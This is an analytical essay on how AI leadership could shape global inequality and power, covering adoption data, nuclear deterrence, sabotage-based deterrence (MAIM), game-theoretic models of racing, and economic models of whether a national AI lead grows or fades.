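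Data on who uses AI fit this better than they fit a simple division between countries that build frontier models and those that don't. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, Microsoft estimated from its own usage data that 16.3 per cent of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 64 per cent, followed by Singapore with 61 per cent. The United States, home to most frontier developers, came 24th with 28 per cent.

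Income seems to matter more than having an AI developer. Microsoft put AI use at 24.7 per cent in the richer countries it calls the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, which Microsoft called a widening divide. But use grew at about the same rate in both groups, so the ratio between them stayed at about 1.75.

Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found a wider gap in the use of Claude, the company's own product. People of working age in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, while those in India used it about a quarter as much as the average and those in Nigeria a fifth. Claude is fairly expensive and many people use it for programming, so its usage figures probably exaggerate the gap in AI use overall. Microsoft counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who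 works with one all day, so its figures probably understate the gap. Neither company measures whether a country gets the best models early enough to compete, which is Leicht's main concern.

### Where experts are scarce

Cheap AI could also narrow the gap. A merely competent AI adviser could improve care far more at a clinic in rural Malawi, which may have no doctor, than at a clinic in Boston that already has specialists. Falling prices and open-weight models bring such help within reach of more clinics. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people in other regions.

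The best evidence from medicine comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. They made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. However, their patients did not report recovering significantly better, and OpenAI helped run the study. The clinics also had trained staff and electronic records, which many poorer clinics lack.

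*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone and colleagues (2025), tested an after-school programme in Nigeria. Secondary school pupils practised English with a chatbot for six weeks under teachers' guidance, while a randomly chosen comparison group got no extra lessons. The pupils in the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move an average pupil past roughly an eighth of the class. Some of that gain presumably came from the extra teaching rather than the chatbot.

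Neither study needed a model that would count as frontier today, which is encouraging for countries that get new models late or can't afford them. A nurse who uses AI to help tell whether a child's cough is pneumonia can benefit from it even if other countries have better models.

AI business advice has produced less encouraging results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2023) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave some of them the same AI mentor, which they could message on their phones. On average it made no difference to their results, but it widened the gap between them. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by 15 to 20 per cent, while those who had been struggling did 8 to 10 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

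## The case that rivals can block a decisive advantage

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, two foreign policy researchers use this comparison to explain why even a country far ahead in AI might be unable to dominate its rivals. Their argument applies only to rivals with nuclear weapons, so a country without them, such as Brazil, might still be dominated. The argument also doesn't rule out the leader growing richer, so it counts against Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but not against Sytsma's economic version.

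Rivals might also sabotage the leader's AI before it is good enough to threaten them. They would have the most reason to do so if AI could defeat their nuclear weapons, or if they thought it could.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. An attacker could remove that ability only by destroying nearly all the other side's weapons at once, blocking the order to launch, or shooting down the missiles that survived.

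Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead could endanger a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. He thinks the cost of countering deterrents has protected them more than the limits of physics have. If AI did most of the engineering, the leader might pay a tenth as much for military hardware while its rival kept paying the old prices. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The country relying on missiles can then add more for less than its opponent spends to stop them. If interceptors cost $100,000, the defender would have the cost advantage instead.

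But that would be a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors. The tenfold fall Pimpale forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic on his own evidence. In the accounts of the two rocket companies he uses, research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending, so costs would fall only two- or threefold if AI did all of that work for nothing. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives one good example of a part that could be made for much less, the star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

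Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites that spot the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, laser satellites that can detect even a stationary one, and underwater drones that follow it. But the wake shows only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather and reach down only about 200 metres, and drones can't yet operate well enough on their own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that the attacker also has to find every submarine at the same moment. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of tracking each, the chance of tracking all ten is only 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it rises to 90 per cent, but a single missed submarine may carry hundreds of warheads.

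China and Russia also keep missiles on mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks the same radar satellites could find these, and because radar works at night and through cloud, moving them in the dark would no longer help much. Decoys and tunnels might still hide them, and the rival could attack the satellites.

A state can keep its command systems off any outside network to protect them from an AI that is good at hacking, as Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Pimpale himself doubts that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright. He thinks it could confuse or delay them, and could fire missiles from submarines on low, flat paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving the defender less time to react.

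Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop missiles that survive a first strike. The United States abandoned this idea after the 1980s because of its cost and is now pursuing it again with its Golden Dome programme. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even a perfect missile shield would not stop torpedoes, stealth bombers or a bomb smuggled in beforehand. It adds, in the attacker's favour, that the shield needs to catch only the missiles that survive. A one-in-ten chance of missing a submarine would worry an attacker less if interceptors would stop most of the submarine's missiles.

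In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon reaches the opposite conclusion from Pimpale. He argues that even a state with a huge economic and military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, because the defender has many countermeasures and the attacker can never test the whole operation. Cheaper engineering doesn't solve the testing problem. Simulations would help, but a president who relied on them would risk losing several cities if they were wrong.

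A leading country may also not want to disarm its rivals. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 but didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could weaken this reluctance by reducing the number of people a strike would kill from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

Fearon has the stronger argument for now, but governments act on what they fear. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might attack because it believed a disarming strike was coming, even if such a strike was not technically feasible. Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons and rely more on launching at the first warning. Horowitz (2026) likewise thinks nuclear states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident in their second strike.

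### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers expect this fear to stop a country from racing too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, and that because every country would expect this, none would try to build it alone. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

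A threatened state might escalate its sabotage in steps, from secretly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of a strike before the rival finishes building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to keep Iran from getting the bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will drift into this standoff anyway, and want to make it safer by clarifying what would provoke an attack, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities.

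None of this works unless states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is dangerously late to react, and that a company could get there in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The evaluator METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign spy agency would have to make that estimate from outside, and its government would then have to decide whether the speed-up justified a war.

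Satellite images can reveal new data centres but not new algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. The United States might miss the next breakthrough, or it might attack needlessly after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. They add that vague lines can deter, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They also say that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it doesn't make rivals more likely to notice a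 breakthrough in time.

States must also be able to stop the AI projects they detect. Hendrycks and Khoja say they can, because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and chip supply chains are fragile. MIRI thinks sabotage would only cause delays, because a developer whose training run is corrupted can return to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other, and neither stopped.

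Delay might still be enough to block a decisive advantage. If the American lead is six months and sabotage delays American companies by six months, the lead is gone. But if both countries lose six months, as the war games suggest they might, the lead stays the same. Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone.

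Finally, the threat of sabotage has to persuade the leading state to give up its AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse, which could mean war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project against attack would be expensive and slow the leader down.

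Nuclear deterrence creates a tension throughout the case for blocking, because it protects China from an American superintelligence but also protects data centres in Texas from Chinese missiles. Bombing those data centres would make sense mainly if China expected its deterrent to fail soon and wanted to act while it still worked.

Delaney offers personal guesses at the odds. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage works as its advocates hope. The same guesses imply about a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States doesn't back down,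 a risk that anyone relying on the first figure also has to weigh.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence breaks down once the first mover expects to win outright. Nuclear deterrence works because both sides would lose a war. With AGI, both share the risk of catastrophe but only the winner benefits, so each would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other finish first. The commentary calls this the "suicide region" and argues that states will race however high the risk.

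That last step goes too far, as an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) helps to show. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. But if it put China's chance at 5 per cent, it would hold back. The technology is just as dangerous in both cases, so each country's fear of the other drives the race, and that fear can change.

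### Why racing may defeat itself

People who want to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first country to succeed gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should be afraid of racing. A rival that expects to lose everything has good reason to attack. An advantage that large probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. And whoever controls a system that can defeat foreign armies could also overthrow their own government.

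If a country's rivals didn't understand what was at stake, they might not attack it, but it would also have little reason to race them. The country couldn't rely on secrecy, because its data centres would be too big to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. With their payoffs, where a higher number is better and A's comes first, it looks like this:

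| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back alone. That must be a slip, because holding back would then always pay.)

If A is sure that B will hold back, it gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If A is sure that B will race, it gets 1 by racing too and nothing by holding back. So it is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, and which happens depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. A little trust is enough, since with these numbers A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in nine.

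If the 2 is changed to a 12, beating a rival who holds back becomes better than mutual restraint. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and get 1, when they could each have had 10 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing rule out this dilemma, but they chose the payoffs, and someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control could reasonably choose the 12.

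Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, leave the question open and work out where the line falls. In their model, two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development. The winner gets *A* and the runner-up gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Two countries that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one wins with a lower probability, *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

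*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is cautious, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by how much winning matters. If *c* is larger than this gain, the countries are in a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 15. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is more than *c*, so both countries race. If nuclear weapons kept the winner from dominating anyone, *A* might be only 60. The gain would then fall to 12, which is less than *c*, and restraint would become stable. So whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent also affects how much reason countries have to race.

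Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are identical, see the dangers in the same way and can direct their companies. Different beliefs could prevent the good outcome. If Washington put *c* at 40 and Beijing put it at 5, Beijing would race regardless, and Washington would do better to race too. In a version of the model with many rounds, caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and when cautious development brings larger benefits in the meantime. People who expect AGI in 2027 should therefore be more pessimistic about cooperation than people who expect it in 2050.

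Restraint also depends on each country being able to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. They borrow the test from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who say arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses without seeing much else. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. Their view seems closer to the truth, since the most powerful general models today are commercial products, and an inspector at a data centre would struggle to tell a superintelligence project from work on a new chatbot.

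Some RAND researchers would rather make it less disastrous to come second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, by making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and developing countermeasures to new weapons. In the RAND model, this amounts to raising *B*, the runner-up's payoff. Raising it from 20 to 60 would again reduce the gain from accelerating from 24 to 12, and neither country would have to trust the other's promises about its nuclear weapons or data centres.

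## Economic models of when a lead grows or fades

How hard countries race depends on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. Abraham and colleagues assume a value for that difference in their model. Two other researchers try to work it out, using economic models of whether a country with better AI keeps pulling away from its rivals or they catch up. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, asks whether one country could end up with nearly all the world's output. Tobias Sytsma of RAND asks the more modest question of when a lead becomes self-reinforcing.

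### Growth that speeds up with size

Davidson makes his argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, output has grown by a roughly steady percentage a year. If two countries both grow by 2 per cent a year, the one that starts out twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its extra output to make more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. His formula for this is

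*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

where *Y₀* is the economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of *k* times its current size. If *k* is 0.02, an economy of size 1 starts out growing by 2 per cent a year and an economy of size 0.5 by 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same steady rate |
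|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 2 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |

(At year 50 the larger economy's output becomes infinite, so the formula can only describe growth before it runs into some physical limit.)

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years behind. That lag never changes, but the larger economy goes from 2 to 11 times the size of the smaller one. In a similar example from Davidson, the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger and both grow by 3 per cent a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times larger.

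Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His formula also treats each country as isolated, so he then considers what happens when countries trade with and copy one another.

### Why the leader needs more than half the world economy

Countries that trade with each other share in each other's growth, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

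Davidson thinks the United States could come to make up more than half of the world economy. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70 per cent. This is a weak precedent, because Britain took four centuries, started from a very small share and never came close to half.

An alliance might pass the threshold sooner. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of the world's output. Without Australia, they would produce 49 per cent. A majority this thin would also take a long time to matter, because by Davidson's formula the alliance's economy would have to grow about fiftyfold before it was twice as large as the rest of the world's. But the other countries might not trade as a single bloc,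 in which case the alliance could outgrow each of them with less than half of the world's output.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that every country would lose two thirds of its output in such a break. The leader would still have the same share of world output, and if its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months, compared with 37 years at 3 per cent growth. He thinks a leader might accept this loss, reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to win a trade deal that protected its lead.

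But the losses might not be equal. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output. If it loses two thirds of its output and the other countries lose half of theirs, the two sides end up equal. A country that led in AI but imported its chips and machinery could easily lose a larger share of its output than the others.

### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson finds the objection that other countries can copy the leader the most convincing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. He expects a leader's discoveries in AI to spread too, unless its government makes a large effort to prevent it.

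His best reason for expecting this is that an American company with superhuman AI would have a huge amount of mental labour to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. One profitable use for the AI would be to tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might keep most of the gain. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

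Each such sale would make the United States richer at first but reduce its share of the future world economy. No single company would have much reason to refuse these sales, so the government would have to forbid them. That would cost American companies a lot of revenue, and their customers might go to Chinese competitors.

Copying helps a follower less as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying. If the leader stopped completely, copying alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never close it, so the follower would need its own research to catch up fully.

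In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions rather than findings. The effect of compute is more informative. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, so in this model a shortage of compute nearly triples the time needed, even though copying is just as easy in both cases.

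The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of those 51 from later doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody try to outgrow the others. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The reply about governments is convincing, but the one about ideology looks weaker since June 2026, when the US government barred all foreigners, including people from allied countries, from Anthropic's newest models.

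Davidson concludes that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block copying. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls and shut authoritarian countries out of advanced AI. It could also happen if a small group seized power and stopped companies from selling technology abroad. So far, the US government has instead approved large sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

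### How fast factories multiply, and what happens in space

A leader also has only a limited time to build up its industry before others get equally good AI. Davidson gives the example of a company that has the best AI to itself for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company finishes with $512 trillion if its machines can double their number every month, but with only about $1.7 trillion if doubling takes a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI. He bets against a company overtaking the rest of the world this way, though he later decided it was more plausible because a software intelligence explosion could produce much better AI before the nine months began.

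Even a country that outgrew everyone else would eventually lose its lead once its growth slowed. Davidson thinks it could avoid this by claiming resources in space, because only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system. Its share would stay the same, but others couldn't obtain those resources by copying its technology.

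To increase its share, it would need some advantage from getting there first. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discussed several such advantages, including scarce orbital slots and the chance to build with material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. They also discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or striking launch sites, so this route depends on military power as well as growth.

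### What a fixed delay does to poor countries

A country can fall far behind even if nobody tries to hold it back. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, makes this point with a simpler model. Income per person in 1800 was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali. Today it is about 25 times higher, although the benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both countries.

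The model assumes that rich countries automate their work over 15 years, by which time their economies are growing 18 per cent a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This is consistent with the length of the delay, since ten years of growth at 18 per cent multiplies income by about five.

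Coefficient Giving expects a delay mainly because machines save less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, an employer would lose $48,000 a year by making the switch, and so would have to wait for machines to get cheaper. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

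If growth stays high everywhere after that, the fivefold gap remains. If the boost from AI fades, poor countries get their share of it later and the gap closes. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Poor countries could also grow faster than rich ones, but only if most progress came from ideas they can copy cheaply rather than from expensive machines.

The result also depends heavily on the 18 per cent growth rate. At 3 per cent, a ten-year delay would leave incomes only about a quarter lower. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth, and presents its figures as what would follow if those economists are wrong.

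### Three gaps that feed one another

In all these examples the follower stays on the leader's path or catches up with the leader. Sytsma looks for conditions under which the follower would fall further behind. His model has one leader and one follower and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware (chips, data centres and the energy they need). Better technology and wider deployment both raise income, which pays for hardware.

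Sytsma measures each gap on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and as long as it has enough hardware, the gaps change each year as follows:

*change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap*

*change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap*

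*change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap*

| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks through copying (negative) or grows because AI improves AI (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
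| β | How much a country improves its AI by using it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.14, a technology gap with nothing to sustain it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens even when deployment makes no difference, because the leader's better AI helps it make further improvements faster than the follower can copy them. In this model, gaps in deployment and hardware always shrink unless another gap sustains them.

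### When a lead feeds itself

A lead can also grow when λx is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader has a technology gap of one unit. Better technology widens the deployment gap by ρ a year, while the existing deployment gap shrinks at the rate λz. These effects balance when the deployment gap reaches ρ ÷ λz, ignoring the minus sign. Experience from this extra use then improves the leader's technology and, by the same reasoning, can sustain a technology gap β ÷ λx times the deployment gap.

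After one trip round this loop, a technology gap of one unit can sustain a technology gap of βρ ÷ (λx × λz). If that is more than one unit, the lead grows, so the condition is

*βρ > λx × λz*

This is a deployment flywheel. The left side is how strongly technology and use improve each other, and the right side is how fast both leads fade.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than it has chips for, so the hardware gap limits the deployment gap. Better technology now has to raise income first, and the leader then spends some of that income on hardware. Extra hardware raises income too and so helps pay for its own expansion, which is why the hardware gap shrinks at the rate λh + μ instead of λh. The condition becomes

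*βμ > λx × (λh + μ)*

Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. If μ outweighs λh, the hardware gap grows by itself and the condition always holds.

Sytsma gives example numbers for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", leads erode quickly and the leader learns very little from deployment. In the "flywheel", leads erode almost as quickly, but deployment and technology strengthen each other a great deal. In the "stable gap", all these forces are moderate or weak.

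| Future | Feedback | Leakage | What a lead of 1 can sustain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall, plentiful hardware | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.08 | Fades |
| Flywheel, plentiful hardware | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 20 | Grows |
| Stable gap, scarce hardware | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | 0.67 | Fades |
| Stable gap, plentiful hardware | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 3.6 | Grows |

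The last two rows differ only in whether hardware is scarce. A worldwide shortage of chips can therefore protect the follower, because the leader can't put its better technology to full use. But this protection is fragile. If the leader spent a larger share of its extra income on hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, its lead would start to grow.

A lead can also fade so slowly that a government that has fallen behind would find little reassurance in it. With the stable-gap numbers and scarce hardware, the lead would eventually halve only about every 32 years.

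### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. Across the eight combinations, the gap shrank back towards zero in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, and income differed a hundredfold within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent.

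To open a hundredfold income gap in 20 years, starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten years.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one. But the share that converged barely changed. If the model is right, the strength of the feedback matters much more than whether the American lead is six months or twelve.

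That result follows from Sytsma's equations, whose parameters stay the same however large the gap gets. A small lead and a large lead therefore either both grow or both fade. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows forever in the model might instead level off, though possibly at a very large size.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the deployment flywheel for two. The flywheel accounted for so few because a leader that deploys more and more AI soon runs short of hardware, and whether its lead keeps growing then depends on the hardware condition. The flywheel's own condition is not especially hard to meet, since βρ averages 0.25 in the simulations while λx × λz can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative.

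In Sytsma's companion essay, the median time to reach a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs reached it in about three years.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62 per cent of the runs. Those runs assume self-reinforcing AI progress from the start, and in this model any positive λx makes the gap grow. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that there is a roughly even chance of AI making one country a hundred times richer than another.

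Of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing progress, about 78 per cent reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only about 5 per cent did, and more than half converged. Someone who puts the chance of self-reinforcing progress at one in five, but accepts all Sytsma's other ranges, should expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 per cent of runs instead of 51 per cent.

The upper limit of 0.50 also looks too high. Sytsma based it on a paper by Eth and Davidson about how much automated research might speed up software progress, so the two economic models are not fully independent. He assumed that automation makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This comes to about 0.5 a year.

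But that figure is how much faster the leader's technology improves than the follower's. In the model, λx is multiplied by the gap, so the leader's extra speed increases as the gap widens. If the leader's technology starts out 28 per cent better and improves by an extra 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, it is about 190 times better after ten years. With a λx of 0.5 instead, it is about eight million billion times better, even without help from deployment.

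Calling every run that didn't converge a decisive economic advantage is also misleading, because about 28 per cent of all runs diverged but stayed below the hundredfold mark. In these runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, a gap it could open by growing 1.3 percentage points faster a year. If the runs that converged are included, about half of the simulations ended with a modest gap or almost none.

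### Whether the follower can still act

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower limits where the leader can deploy its AI, for instance through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. The table shows the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have opened by year 20.

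| Policy | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Acting earlier works better, especially in runs where progress reinforces itself. In those runs, strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early, and 12 per cent of the time if it acts once the leader is five times as rich. The companion essay makes the stronger claim that weak policies adopted early consistently do better than strong ones adopted late.

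The published results don't show this clearly. Without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial still prevented 93 per cent of hundredfold gaps at the late starting point, and starting earlier made little difference. Weak denial at the same point prevented only 30 per cent. So the strength of denial matters a great deal as well as its timing, though the figures for these cases come from only about 80 runs.

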